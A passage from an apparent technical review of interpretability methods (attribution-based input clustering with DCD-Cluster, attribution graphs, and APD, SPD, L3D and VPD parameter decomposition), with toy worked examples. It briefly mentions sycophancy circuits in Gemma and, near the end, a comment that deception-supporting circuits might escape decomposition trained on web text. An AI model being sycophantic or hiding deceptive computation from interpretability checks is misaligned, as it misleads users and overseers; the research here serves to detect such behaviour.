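Rai and colleagues found that circuits often fail to transfer between versions of one task, and proposed adding a grouping step before ordinary circuit discovery. Their implementation, DCD-Cluster, first uses EAP-IG to score every connection in the network on every example. This produces roughly ten thousand scores per example for GPT-2 small and a million for Llama-3.1-8B.

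For each example, DCD-Cluster then keeps the smallest set of connections whose absolute scores account for 99% of the total. It replaces the scores of these connections with 1 and all other scores with 0. This prevents a few very large scores from dominating the comparison, though Rai and colleagues report similar results without it.

These invented scores for five examples and six connections show the effect:

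| Example | a | b | c | d | e | f | Connections kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0.05 | 0 | a, b, c |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.03 | a, b, c |
| 3 | 6 | 4 | 0.06 | 0 | 0 | 0 | a, b |
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 | a, d, e |
| 5 | 3 | 0 | 0.04 | −3 | 2 | 2 | a, d, e, f |

In example 1, the sizes add up to 10.05, and a, b and c make up 99.5% of that. Example 1 becomes (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0) and example 4 becomes (1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0).

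A real list is much longer, so DCD-Cluster reduces it to 20 numbers by principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the examples vary most. It then applies k-means, which starts with $K$ centres, assigns each example to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its examples, and repeats these two steps until the groups stop changing. The six connections in the table need no reduction. With $K=2$, k-means puts examples 1, 2 and 3 in one group and 4 and 5 in the other.

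The algorithm also needs a value for $K$. Let $W_K$ be the sum of the squared distances from the examples to their centres. In the table, $W_1=5.6$, $W_2=1.17$ and $W_3=0.5$. More groups always reduce $W_K$ or leave it the same, so the question is whether it falls faster than it would for data without groups. The gap statistic compares it with artificial datasets (20 of them here) whose points are spread evenly over the same range:

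$$\mathrm{Gap}(K)=\overline{\log W_K^{\mathrm{artificial}}}-\log W_K.$$

DCD-Cluster takes the smallest $K$ whose gap is at least as large as the gap for $K+1$, minus an allowance for sampling error.

The last step is to find a circuit for each group in the usual way, by averaging the original scores within the group and keeping the connections with the highest averages. If we averaged over all five examples in the table and kept three connections, the circuit would be a, b and c. That circuit suits the first three examples but omits every connection that distinguishes the other two. A separate circuit for examples 4 and 5 would include e and f.

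Choosing connections by their average score would leave out d, although d matters a lot in both examples, because its scores of 3 and −3 average to zero. Connection d helps the right answer in one example and works against it in the other, which might be a good reason to put the examples in separate groups. But DCD-Cluster discards the signs before it forms the groups.

### What the clusters contained

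Rai and colleagues first tested whether DCD-Cluster could separate tasks. For GPT-2 small, they mixed about a thousand prompts from three versions of IOI and three of sequence completion. The gap statistic chose seven clusters, and each contained prompts from only one task. Of the four IOI clusters, one mostly had prompts with three people, one had ordinary prompts with two, and two had prompts with letters for names. The three sequence-completion clusters mixed sequences of different lengths. Circuits from the IOI clusters worked on IOI prompts and scored near zero on almost all the sequence-completion prompts, and vice versa. Every cluster also contained only one task in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama.

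A control experiment split the same prompts at random into groups of the same sizes. Each random group contained both tasks, and its circuit worked on both. So the grouping matters, but this test is fairly easy, because IOI prompts and repeated lists of names look so different that counting verbs would probably separate them. A harder control would cluster the prompts by their wording and check whether the attribution scores add anything.

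The number of clusters is also less certain than the clean separation suggests. With other clustering algorithms, the gap statistic gave 6 to 12 clusters for the GPT-2 mixture and 7 to 13 for Qwen's.

Separating versions of a single task is harder. For sets of two or three versions, the gap statistic gave a median of ten groups, so the researchers set the number of groups, $K$, to the number of versions. They still didn't give the algorithm each prompt's version, but nobody would know the number of groups in ordinary text.

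With this help, DCD-Cluster separated the versions well in the seven pairs where neither version's circuit had transferred to the other. All the IOI prompts and 87–99% of the entity-binding prompts fell into clusters dominated by one version, compared with 50% for random assignment. The circuits differed less clearly between versions. In four of the seven pairs, different circuits worked on different versions, which appears as two blocks in a plot of every circuit's score on every prompt. A fifth pair had a weaker, lopsided pattern. Random splits also produced a boundary between the versions in two of the seven pairs.

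These block patterns aren't very independent evidence. A cluster made up almost entirely of letter prompts has a circuit close to the one for letter prompts, and Rai and colleagues had selected these pairs because such circuits don't transfer. One might therefore have expected a clear pattern in all seven. Small samples may partly explain why that didn't happen, since the IOI clusters drew on about 99 prompts per version and the transfer experiment used 600.

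For the other 129 pairs, where at least one circuit had transferred, DCD-Cluster was not consistently better than random splits. Its groups sometimes conflicted with the transfer results. In Llama, it put ABBA and BABA sentences in one cluster and most passive sentences in another, whereas the transfer test had paired ABBA sentences with the passive ones. The clustering may have reflected differences in the passive sentences' wording, including their last word.

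The clusters for entity binding fit the earlier results better. When the prompt listed eight boxes and the algorithm had to form eight groups, it isolated most questions about the first and last boxes and mixed together questions about the six in between. One would expect this if the mechanism changes gradually from one position to the next.

Rai and colleagues describe their clusters as hypotheses about mechanisms, which seems right. They ran the method only on tasks they had selected, each with its own reference prompts, and the choice of these prompts affects both the clusters and the circuits.

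### Grouping a model's answers to one question

*Shared Semantics, Divergent Mechanisms* (Cho, Roh and Kim, 2026) clusters the different continuations a model might give to a single prompt. Continuations can share a meaning but depend on different features of the prompt, or differ in meaning but depend on the same features. Clustering by meaning alone produced groups that were poor by attribution, which measures dependence on those features, and clustering by attribution alone produced groups that were poor by meaning. The method looks for groups that are reasonably coherent in both ways.

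They used Qwen3-8B and 300 questions from AmbigQA, a collection of ambiguous questions, and sampled 500 answers to each. A separate model turned each answer's meaning into a vector $e_n$. For the mechanism, they used transcoders, which are networks trained to imitate an MLP layer's computation using a few active features. If $h_j$ is the activation of feature $j$ at some position in the question and $\ell_t$ is the logit of the answer's $t$-th token, measured relative to the average logit, then the attribution over an answer of $T$ tokens is

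$$a_n[j]=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}h_j\,\frac{\partial \ell_t}{\partial h_j}.$$

The clustering minimises

$$H+\beta\big[\gamma D_e+(1-\gamma)D_a\big].$$

$D_e$ and $D_a$ measure how far the answers are from their cluster's centre in meaning and in attribution. $H$ is the entropy of the cluster sizes, which is zero for a single cluster and grows as the answers spread over more clusters. A larger $\beta$ favours more clusters, and $\gamma$ sets the weight on meaning. The algorithm starts with one cluster, splits a cluster when the gain in coherence exceeds the rise in entropy, and removes clusters that add too little coherence to justify the entropy they add.

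For a question about who sang a song, a low $\beta$ grouped the answers into three clusters by style: a solo artist with the song's title in bold, a band with some extra description, and a solo artist with plainer formatting. The names, many of them invented by the model, varied freely within each cluster. Higher values of $\beta$ gave five clusters and then nine, and each cluster's most important features overlapped most with those of the coarser cluster it came from. An auditor who wanted to know why the model names the wrong singer would probably group the answers by singer, so the coarsest clusters would not help much.

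Cho and colleagues report that their method had the lowest combined error in 94% of settings, compared with k-means on meaning alone or attribution alone at a similar entropy. I would not rely on this figure, partly because their method directly minimises the error used for scoring and k-means doesn't. In one setting, the attribution errors also probably come from different calculations. The new method kept nearly all the answers to each question in a single cluster and had an error of 18.85, while k-means on attributions had about two clusters and an error of 45.08. Dividing the same answers into more groups can't increase this error if one measures each group from its own best centre.

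The intervention is better evidence. From each cluster, the researchers took the most typical answer and its 5 or 10 most important features. They changed those features' activations by between −100% and +100% and measured the effect on the logits of other answers in the cluster. The rank correlation between the strength of the change and the effect was 0.20 to 0.35, depending on the settings. It was 0.10 to 0.22 when the features came from a random answer in the same cluster, and close to zero for clusters based on meaning alone. The typical answer represents its cluster better than a random member does, although the correlations are weak. The measure also doesn't compare effects across clusters, so features that made every answer more likely would give a positive correlation.

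It is less clear whether these clusters correspond to different mechanisms. Because the model reads from left to right and the answer comes after the question, the activations on the question are the same for all 500 answers, and only the derivatives differ. The clusters therefore show how one set of activations supports different words, and they omit any features the model computes while writing the answer. The objective also uses another network's measure of which answers are similar in meaning, so the groups don't come from Qwen's computation alone.

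### Attribution graphs

Researchers have recently put much of their effort into attribution graphs, which trace how features affect one another on one prompt. In the version that *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes, the nodes are the input tokens, the transcoder features active at each position, and the output logits. Each connection has a weight that estimates how much one node contributed to another. In the simplest case, as *Circuit Insights* (2025) sets out, the contribution of feature $i$ to a later feature $j$ at the same position is

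$$h_i\,(d_i\cdot r_j),$$

where $h_i$ is the first feature's activation, $d_i$ is the direction it writes to and $r_j$ is the direction the second feature reads from. The part in brackets depends only on the weights of the transcoders and is the same for every prompt.

A graph of this kind could describe each input for clustering. The graphs for many prompts would form a table much like the toy one above, with prompts as rows and features or connections as columns. Finding a task decomposition would mean grouping the rows. Most recent work instead groups the columns, combining related features into "supernodes" so that people can read the graph.

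*Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes a clustering technique to reduce the human labour of making these groups. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) has a language model sort the 50 most influential features on a prompt by meaning. The model's instructions favour names that make the graph easy to read and forbid groups for grammatical patterns, such as features that promote the word "of". That rule is sensible for a diagram but would be bad for finding a network's own categories, some of which seem to be largely grammatical. *ADAG* (2026) comes closer to working at scale. It traces a whole dataset of questions about capitals and groups features into 64 supernodes by their attributions across that dataset. However, it still groups features rather than inputs, and the prompts all come from one task.

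No work published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have grouped the attribution graphs of many thousands of varied prompts. The closest work is by Rai and colleagues, who clustered about a thousand prompts, and by Franco and colleagues, who traced circuits for individual IOI prompts. Neither group used transcoder graphs. Cho and colleagues clustered 150,000 answers, but did so separately for each question and used only direct effects on the output.

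One obstacle is that positions rarely match between prompts. A node represents a feature at a particular token, and the seventh token of one sentence has no natural counterpart in another. To get around this, Marks and colleagues summed effects over positions, which discards information that could matter. In IOI, a head that reads the second "John" has a different role from one that reads the last word.

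A more serious problem for IOI is that these graphs usually hold attention fixed. They show what a head copied from "Mary" but not how the model computed where the head should attend. In GPT-2 small, ABBA and BABA sentences differ mainly in that computation, so their graphs could be nearly identical even though the model arrived at the name differently.

### The same connections with different computations

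All these methods assume that similar attributions mean a similar mechanism. This assumption can fail because an attribution score reduces everything that passes along a connection to one number. Suppose a connection carries the vector (3, 0) on one input, where the derivative of the output is (2, 0), and carries (0, 2) on another input, where the derivative is (0, 3). If the reference value is zero, the estimated effect of removing the signal is −6 both times. The clustering algorithm therefore receives the same number for both inputs, even though the two signals are at right angles.

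Real networks reuse heads this way, for example on the IOI prompts that Franco and colleagues translated. Clustering those prompts by signals separated the languages, while clustering by heads alone would tend to group them together.

Attribution scores can still pick up such differences indirectly, if the different signals come from different components. When Rai and colleagues clustered IOI prompts for GPT-2 small, most ABBA sentences fell into one group and most BABA sentences into another, the same division that Franco and colleagues found from signals. In Qwen and Llama, the two orders shared a cluster. Either these models treat the two orders alike or the scores miss the difference. Tracing the models' signals would help determine which.

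Measuring connections instead of heads only partly solves the problem. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) points out that two tasks might share important heads only because their rankings happen to agree, so it traces the connections as well. In Gemma-2-2B, the effects of 275 connections in a sycophancy task (where the model agrees with a user's false claim) and in a factual task correlated at 0.993, which makes a coincidence very unlikely. But the correlation compares only the sizes of the effects, so a connection could be equally important in both tasks while carrying different information in each.

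Each transcoder feature writes to a single direction, so a connection between two features always carries the same kind of signal and varies only in strength. This reduces the problem, but only if each feature means the same thing on every input.

### Different connections with the same computation

The opposite error is to separate inputs that the network handles in the same way. Rai and colleagues' data on addition in Llama seem to contain an example. The circuit for sums in symbols, such as "10 + 50 =", scored 1.00 on sums phrased in words, where the dedicated circuit scored 0.97. In the other direction, the circuit for worded sums scored 0.90 on sums in symbols, compared with 0.93. The circuits are almost interchangeable, but they have few connections in common:

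| Circuits compared | Shared connections, as a fraction of those in either |
|---|---|
| Two halves of the prompts for one version | 0.58 |
| Sums in symbols and sums in words | 0.35 |
| The seven pairs where neither circuit transfers | 0.30–0.48 |
| Two random sets of the same size | 0.026 |

The circuits for the two kinds of sum overlap as little as those of pairs whose circuits fail on each other. DCD-Cluster separated the two kinds perfectly. The circuits may do the same calculation after processing the question in different ways. Or each circuit, with about 50,000 connections, may be large enough to include the part that the other kind of sum needs. In either case, the clusters would be a poor predictor of which circuit works on which inputs.

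*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) extracts circuits from inputs in different frequency bands and finds that they differ in structure. But a core shared by most bands, containing 48–91% of a circuit's nodes, recovers nearly all the performance. The connections found in only one band improve performance in the others too, so they aren't specific to that band's inputs. Many of them belong to heads that attend mostly to the start of the text or spread their attention widely. Even two extractions from the same band could give structurally different circuits for the same computation.

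*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) reports several circuits with little overlap for a single task. Its test is easier to pass than matching the model's logit difference, since a circuit only has to give the right continuation a higher probability than the wrong one. DCD-Cluster scores connections in the full network, which contains all of these circuits, so they don't by themselves make two similar prompts look different. But redundancy can make the scores misleading. If either of two components is enough for the right answer, removing one changes little, so both may get low scores even though the input depends on having at least one of them.

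## Splitting the weights into parts that different inputs use

Parameter decomposition starts with a network's weights, whereas clustering methods start with its inputs and look for ones it processes alike. It splits the weights into parts, called parameter components, so that the network needs only a few of them for any one input. The set of components an input needs then describes its task. Inputs that need the same set belong to the same task, and inputs that have only some components in common belong to overlapping tasks.

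These components can each extend over several heads or layers, and nobody sets the boundaries between them before training, whereas the designers of a mixture-of-experts model set the boundaries between experts in advance.

### Two tasks in one matrix

Suppose a layer multiplies its input by a matrix $W$. Inputs of kind A are multiples of (1, 1), and inputs of kind B are multiples of (1, −1).

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}4&-2\\3&1\end{pmatrix}=\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\2&2\end{pmatrix}}_{P_1}+\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}3&-3\\1&-1\end{pmatrix}}_{P_2}$$

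No entry, row or column of $W$ serves only one kind of input, but $P_1$ and $P_2$ each do. Both are rank-one matrices, meaning each is a column vector $u$ times a row vector $v^\top$. For $P_1$, $u=(1,2)$ and $v=(1,1)$. For $P_2$, $u=(3,1)$ and $v=(1,-1)$. Given an input $x$, a rank-one matrix outputs $u$ multiplied by $v^\top x$, so it reads from the direction $v$ and writes to the direction $u$.

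| Input | Kind | Output of $P_1$ | Output of $P_2$ | Output of $W$ | Parts needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | A | (2, 4) | (0, 0) | (2, 4) | $P_1$ |
| (1, −1) | B | (0, 0) | (6, 2) | (6, 2) | $P_2$ |
| (2, 0) | A plus B | (2, 4) | (6, 2) | (8, 6) | Both |

Unlike a partition, the set of needed parts shows that the third input belongs to both tasks.

We could split $W$ into two rank-one matrices in other ways, such as by putting each column in its own matrix. On (1, 1), those two parts output (4, 3) and (−2, 1), so the input needs both, and so does (1, −1). The first split is better because each kind of input needs only one part. Singular value decomposition wouldn't find the first split because it requires the two $u$ vectors to be at right angles, and (1, 2) and (3, 1) are not.

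### Three losses

In a real network, nobody knows the kinds of input in advance, so a training procedure has to find the split. The first such method was Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition, or APD, which Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, tested on small artificial networks. They write all the network's weights as one long vector $\theta^*$ and look for components $P_1,\dots,P_C$ of the same length that make three losses small:

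$$\mathcal L_{\text{faithful}}=\mathrm{MSE}\Big(\theta^*,\sum_{c}P_c\Big),\qquad \mathcal L_{\text{minimal}}=D\big(f_{\theta^*}(x),f_{\kappa(x)}(x)\big),$$

$$\mathcal L_{\text{simple}}=\sum_c s_c(x)\sum_{l,m}|\lambda_{c,l,m}|^p.$$

The first loss is the mean squared difference between the original weights and the sum of the components. Without it, the components could reproduce the network's outputs through a different computation. "Faithful" is therefore stricter here than for circuits, where it concerns only behaviour.

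For the second loss, APD uses gradients to estimate how much each component contributed to the output on input $x$. It adds up only the $k$ components with the highest estimates to get the weights $\kappa(x)$, runs the network $f$ with those weights, and measures the difference $D$ from the original output. In practice it fixes the number of active components for a batch of inputs rather than for each input. With one active component in the example above, the column split gives (4, 3) on the first input instead of (2, 4), so this loss penalizes that split.

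These two losses would both be zero if a single component contained the whole network. The third loss rules out that solution. In this loss, $s_c(x)$ is 1 if component $c$ is active and 0 otherwise, and $\lambda_{c,l,m}$ are the singular values of the component's matrix in layer $l$. The matrix's rank is the number of its nonzero singular values. Since $p$ lies between 0 and 1, the loss is lower when a few large values replace many small ones. With $p=0.5$, one singular value of 4 adds 2 to the loss, while four singular values of 1 add 4.

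### Networks with known answers

The simplest test network compresses five numbers, most of them zero, into two and then tries to recover them:

$$\hat x=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top Wx+b).$$

If only the third number is nonzero, only the third column of $W$ matters. The correct decomposition therefore has five components with one column each, and APD found them. Singular value decomposition could have found at most two components, because $W$ has only two rows.

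In the second network, 50 neurons compute $x_i+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i)$ for each of 100 inputs, so each neuron has to contribute to the computation for several inputs. APD found a component for each input. To test these components, Braun and colleagues repeatedly removed half of them at random. The output usually changed little if they kept the components for the active inputs, but it changed a lot if they removed them. Some components also did part of the computation for a second input. This happened more often in a third network, which also had 50 neurons but split them between two layers, although its components did extend across both layers as they should.

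Braun and colleagues say the method is suitable only for toy models. Each component takes as much memory as the whole network, and finding the right answer often took extensive tuning. Choosing $k$ was especially awkward because researchers must know roughly how many mechanisms an input uses before they have found any.

### Random ablation

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) replaced the large components with rank-one pieces, each confined to one weight matrix. For a 768 by 3,072 matrix, a full component has about 2.4 million numbers, while a rank-one piece has 3,840. A matrix can be split into more pieces than it has rows or columns, which is necessary when a network packs many computations into a few dimensions.

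Their method, SPD, has no $k$ and doesn't estimate importance from gradients. A small auxiliary network predicts an importance $g_c(x)$ between 0 and 1 for each piece, and SPD tests the prediction by ablating the piece. It draws a random number $r_c$ between 0 and 1 and replaces the weight matrix with

$$W'=\sum_c m_c\,u_cv_c^\top,\qquad m_c=g_c(x)+\big(1-g_c(x)\big)r_c.$$

A piece with an importance of 1 stays as it is. A piece with an importance of 0 can shrink by any amount, and one with 0.95 by at most 5%. The whole loss is

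$$\mathcal L_{\text{faithful}}+\beta_1D\big(f_{W'}(x),f_W(x)\big)+\beta_2\,\mathcal L_{\text{layerwise}}+\beta_3\sum_c|g_c(x)|^p.$$

The second term penalises any change in the output when all the matrices are masked at once. The third does the same with one layer masked at a time, which makes training less noisy. The last term pushes every importance towards zero, so a piece keeps a high importance only if ablating it changes the output.

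Partial ablation matters because parts can cancel each other out. Suppose we add two parts to the example, $N$, which outputs (2, 0) on the input (1, 1), and $-N$, which outputs (−2, 0). The parts still sum to $W$, and removing both new ones leaves the output at (2, 4). But if the random masks are 0.8 for $N$ and 0.3 for $-N$, the output becomes (3, 4). SPD therefore can't treat both as unnecessary, while a method that only tried removing them together would.

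SPD also avoids the shrinkage caused by APD's simplicity loss, which made the components smaller than the weights they were meant to match. For the compression network, the researchers compared each true column with the most similar column among the recovered parts. They scored the match in direction and in length, and a perfect score for each is 1.

| Network | Direction, APD | Length, APD | Direction, SPD | Length, SPD |
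|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 numbers into 2 | 0.998 | 0.893 | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| 40 numbers into 10 | 0.996 | 0.935 | 1.000 | 1.010 |

SPD also succeeded on two networks where APD had failed. One spreads its neurons over three layers. The other has an extra matrix in the middle that copies its input unchanged. In the five-number version of this second network, SPD correctly found five pieces that different inputs need and two that almost every input needs.

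APD and SPD give different results for the network with 50 neurons and 100 inputs. Both split the matrix that feeds the neurons into 100 parts. APD also split the matrix after the neurons into about 100 parts, one for each input, whereas SPD found 50 pieces that are active together and so form one large component. Bushnaq and colleagues think APD was wrong because $k$ was poorly chosen, but they also say they were originally unsure what the right answer was. When $\beta_3$ was too high, SPD also gave about 100 pieces for this matrix, with worse reconstruction. So the "known answer" was less certain than the term suggests, even in a network built to have one. The results for several layers also varied with the random starting point.

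### Directions that reconstruct gradients

*Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition* (Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey, 2025) combines weight decomposition with gradients. Its method, L3D, writes each gradient as a sum of a few directions in weight space, so an input can belong to several tasks, whereas gradient clustering puts each gradient in one group.

The gradients aren't those of the usual training loss. For each input $x_i$, L3D takes the network's output on another, randomly chosen input as a reference $y_r$ and computes $\nabla_WD(f(x_i,W),y_r)$, which describes how the weights would have to change to move the first output towards or away from the second. It then learns two matrices, $V^{\text{in}}$ and $V^{\text{out}}$, such that

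$$\nabla_WD\approx V^{\text{out}}\Lambda V^{\text{in}}\nabla_WD.$$

$V^{\text{in}}$ turns the gradient into a list of strengths, one for each direction. $\Lambda$ keeps the largest and sets the rest to zero, and $V^{\text{out}}$ turns what remains back into a gradient. L3D does not use the correct answer, so it avoids the coin problem of gradient clustering.

In the network that compresses five numbers into two, L3D found the five expected directions, with a reconstruction error of 19%. Chrisman and colleagues attribute the error to interference when several numbers are nonzero at once. Moving the weights along one direction mainly changed the outputs for inputs that used the corresponding number. The researchers also report preliminary results on a real transformer and an image network.

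L3D's directions need not be parts of the network's weights, however. Take the input (1, 1) in the earlier example, with $W$'s output on (1, −1) as the reference and squared error as $D$. The gradient is

$$2\left[\begin{pmatrix}2\\4\end{pmatrix}-\begin{pmatrix}6\\2\end{pmatrix}\right]\begin{pmatrix}1&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}-8&-8\\4&4\end{pmatrix}.$$

This is at right angles to $P_1$, the only part needed for the input. It reads from the same direction as $P_1$, (1, 1), so it could still help identify inputs of kind A. But it describes how to change the output for such inputs rather than how $W$ produces it.

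### From toy models to a language model

*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Smith, 2025) adapted SPD to sequences of tokens. Christensen and Smith recovered the expected two-step circuit in a toy transformer built to continue repeated patterns, and also applied the method to GPT-2 small. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) describes the GPT-2 work as a decomposition of a single layer. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues decomposed all the attention and MLP matrices of a four-layer language model with 67 million weights, which they had trained on part of the Pile.

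Their method, VPD, makes two main changes to SPD. First, it also searches for the most damaging ablations. Random masks will rarely ablate one of the few harmful combinations among thousands of pieces, so VPD adjusts the masks by gradient ascent to make the output as wrong as possible, while leaving intact the pieces it has marked as important.

This requirement rules out splitting the weights into a separate component for every training text, where each component reproduces the right output for its own text and is declared unnecessary on all other texts. That split would be useless for finding tasks, because each text would need only one component and would count as its own task. It fails the requirement because its components would interfere with one another as soon as some of the supposedly unnecessary ones were partly switched on.

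The second change addresses pieces that serve two unrelated tasks. If $P_1$ and $P_2$ had the same $u$, their sum would be rank-one too, and SPD would have no reason to separate them. VPD therefore adds a penalty that grows faster than the number of tokens on which a piece is important. For a piece with an importance of 1 on $n$ tokens and 0 elsewhere, the penalty is proportional to

$$n\log_2(1+n).$$

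A piece needed on 14 tokens gets a penalty of 54.7, while two pieces needed on 7 tokens each get a combined penalty of 42. Simply counting the tokens on which each piece is needed would give a total of 14 in both cases.

The researchers allowed 38,912 pieces for the 24 matrices. About 10,000 were ever important to any real extent, and an average token position needed 205 of them, or 2.1%. How well those pieces account for the model depends on what happens to the rest:

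| Treatment of the pieces judged unnecessary | Loss on new text | Share of training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All kept in full | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Shrunk at random | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| All removed | 2.94 | 11.8% |

The last column shows how much of its training the original model had completed when it reached the same loss. With only the needed pieces, the model predicts text about as well as it did after 12% of its training, and the typical probability it gives the right token (the geometric mean) is about a fifth lower than the original model's. The sets of needed pieces therefore leave out much of what the model learned later. They also fail under a search for harmful ablations, with the KL divergence from the original model reaching 0.83 after 20 steps and 25 after 160. Bushnaq and colleagues think full robustness may be the wrong goal, since a search can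 add up tiny amounts of interference from parts that hardly matter, but they don't know how much robustness is enough.

### Comparison with transcoders

They also trained transcoders and used them to replace all four MLP layers at once. With the same number of active units, VPD raised the loss less than the transcoders did, whichever way the researchers counted the units. The comparison wasn't fair, because VPD was trained to produce the right final output, while the transcoders were trained to produce the right activations in each layer. When both were trained on the same objective, VPD no longer had a lead, although it still did better when tested on an objective it wasn't trained for.

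To compare how coherent the units are, the researchers gave a language model several texts, all but one of which activated the same unit, and had it pick the odd one out. When the researchers ignored importances below 0.1, VPD's pieces scored about as well as ordinary transcoder features and better than features of transcoders trained on the final output.

A more important difference for finding tasks is the number of units each method uses. When researchers allowed transcoders more features, nearly all the extra features were used, so broad features split into narrower ones. VPD used 6,500 to 7,000 pieces when allowed anywhere from half to four times the original number, counting pieces active at least once in a million tokens. The number of pieces therefore seems to come mostly from the model, whereas someone has to choose the number of groups for k-means and spectral clustering. The number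 of pieces can still depend on the penalties, as it did with SPD.

### What the pieces do

Many of the pieces each respond to one recognisable kind of text. In the second layer's attention, for example, one piece of the query matrix responds to forms of "to be" and similar verbs, and one piece of the key matrix responds to "it". Together they help the model detect phrases such as "it is". A piece of the value matrix responds to conjunctions such as "and" and "or".

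With such pieces, researchers can split an attention score into a sum of interactions between a query piece $c$ and a key piece $c'$. If we ignore the adjustment for distance between positions, the score is

$$\sum_{c,c'}(x_d^\top v_c)\,(u_c^\top u_{c'})\,(v_{c'}^\top x_s),$$

where $x_d$ is the vector at the current position and $x_s$ the vector at an earlier one. This is much like the sum that Franco and colleagues used to trace signals in GPT-2 small, but VPD chose its directions so that the model could often do without them.

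Most attention pieces span several heads. One pair of pieces makes heads throughout the layer attend to recent tokens, and removing the query piece greatly weakened that attention. The two pieces are important on 96.7% and 99.8% of tokens, so their use barely helps identify an input's task. But other pieces could distinguish inputs that use the same heads. If someone decomposed GPT-2 small's attention layers this way, ABBA and BABA sentences might need different pieces of the same query and key matrices.

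The researchers tested one piece by editing it by hand. It was active mainly on the first characters of emoticons, and they changed the direction it writes to so that the model would continue with "o", as in a surprised face. The edit worked, but ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples had fewer side effects at the same level of success. The researchers call their example cherry-picked, and five other pieces in the same matrix also responded to emoticons.

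### The active sets of two sentences

VPD requires the right outputs at every position, so the 205 pieces needed at a token can include some that the model uses for predictions several words later, as well as those it needs to predict the next token. To find the pieces needed for a single prediction, Bushnaq and colleagues kept the pieces fixed and trained new importances for that prediction alone.

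They did this for "The princess lost her crown" and "The prince lost his crown", at the point where the model predicts "her" or "his". They used two criteria. The stricter one requires the prediction to stay right under both random and deliberately harmful ablations of everything outside the set. The other requires it to be right only when everything outside the set is removed.

| Criterion | Pieces for "her" | Pieces for "his" | Pieces in both |
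|---|---|---|---|
| Survives harmful ablations | 150 | 160 | 95 |
| Works with everything else removed | 6 | 6 | 0 |

The two sentences are closely related tasks by the stricter criterion. Much of what they share concerns the verb "lost", which is likely to be followed by a pronoun. Only the first set includes the pieces that carry forward the information that "princess" is female. The sentences have nothing in common by the weaker criterion, although most people would call them the same task.

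The small sets are also misleading about how the model works. The six pieces for "her" raise its probability from 0.586 to 0.895, but harmful ablations reduce it to below 0.0005. The six pieces are enough to produce "her" only when every piece that might favour another word is absent. Running the "princess" sentence with the six pieces for "his" produces "his", which suggests that the male pronoun is the default and that the model needs particular pieces to override it.

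The larger sets aren't final either, because harmful ablations still lower the probability of "her" to 0.443 and of "his" to 0.383. The researchers also used a lower penalty on the number of pieces for the second sentence, which may explain the difference between 150 and 160.

### From pieces to tasks

With thousands of pieces and about 200 active at a time, few tokens are likely to need exactly the same set. If every distinct set were a task, there would be nearly as many tasks as tokens, which is the problem linear regions had. Researchers would still have to decide which differences between sets matter.

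But the sets have an advantage over the on/off codes of a ReLU network, because their parts can combine. If a model processes subject and language separately, a medical text in Spanish should need both the components for medicine and those for Spanish.

The sets also omit how each piece contributes. Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs that some pieces took part in two unrelated computations, depending on whether $v^\top x$ was positive or negative. Such a piece would appear in the sets for both kinds of input. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) defines a piece's contribution as $g_c(x)\,v_c^\top x$, which keeps the sign and would separate the two kinds.

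A second problem is how to join rank-one pieces into whole mechanisms. In toy models, researchers knew which pieces belonged together. For the language model, Bushnaq and colleagues joined pieces that tend to be important at the same token, choosing the grouping that allows the shortest description. One resulting component joins pieces from two layers that respond to an opening angle bracket. But the method only compares pieces at the same token, so it would miss a mechanism whose query piece acts at one token and whose key piece acts at another, as in induction heads. The researchers didn't tune the grouping carefully and rarely used it.

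### Cost and the choice of data

VPD's importance predictor is a transformer with eight layers of width 2,048. Those dimensions imply about 400 million weights in its layers alone, six times as many as in the model it describes. A larger model might not need a proportionally larger predictor, but nobody has yet shown this.

In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey reduce the computation required by decomposing only the parts of the weights that the model needs for chosen inputs. One large component handles everything else. In a small transformer, they extracted a submodel for CSS, the language that sets the style of web pages. This is useful to someone interested in CSS, but the researcher again chooses the task, and the method can only find divisions within it.

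*Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) works on models as large as Qwen3.5-27B and reports better circuits for the compute used than learned sparse replacements. Its units have few read and write connections, but a unit with only ten connections could still be needed for every sentence. The method therefore shows that factoring a large model's weights is feasible, but not that the factors can be used to identify the model's tasks.

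Even with unlimited compute, the result would depend on the text used for the decomposition. In the two-task example, suppose A and B inputs always arrive added together in equal amounts, as in (2, 0). The second number is then always zero, and the first column of $W$ is enough to give (8, 6). A decomposition that minimises the number of needed parts would find one part and one task. If A inputs later arrived alone, the network would also need the second column, even though a different split could have handled them with one part.

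A commenter on the LessWrong post *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* is similarly unsure whether the current method could separate two circuits that are both active on nearly all data. The commenter expects the problem to be much easier once each circuit is inactive on some inputs.

The opposite case may matter more for safety. Another comment on the *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* post considers circuits that are rarely active on pretraining text but become active much more often after further training because they support deception. Such a circuit would hardly affect the losses in a decomposition based on web text, so its pieces might be merged with others or end up among those that are never important. Researchers would have to include text that activates the circuit, and they might not know what that text looks like.

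## Testing whether a grouping belongs to the network

A clustering algorithm will divide almost any set of inputs into groups, even if the network handles them all the same way. The groups may come from the wording of the inputs, the attribution method or the algorithm's settings rather than from the network. To check, researchers can test whether the method finds the right groups in a case where they are already known, whether its groups do better than random ones, and whether the groups stay much the same when the random seed, settings or method changes. They can also intervene on the network, by removing the components it uses for one group or by training it on one example and measuring the effect on the others.

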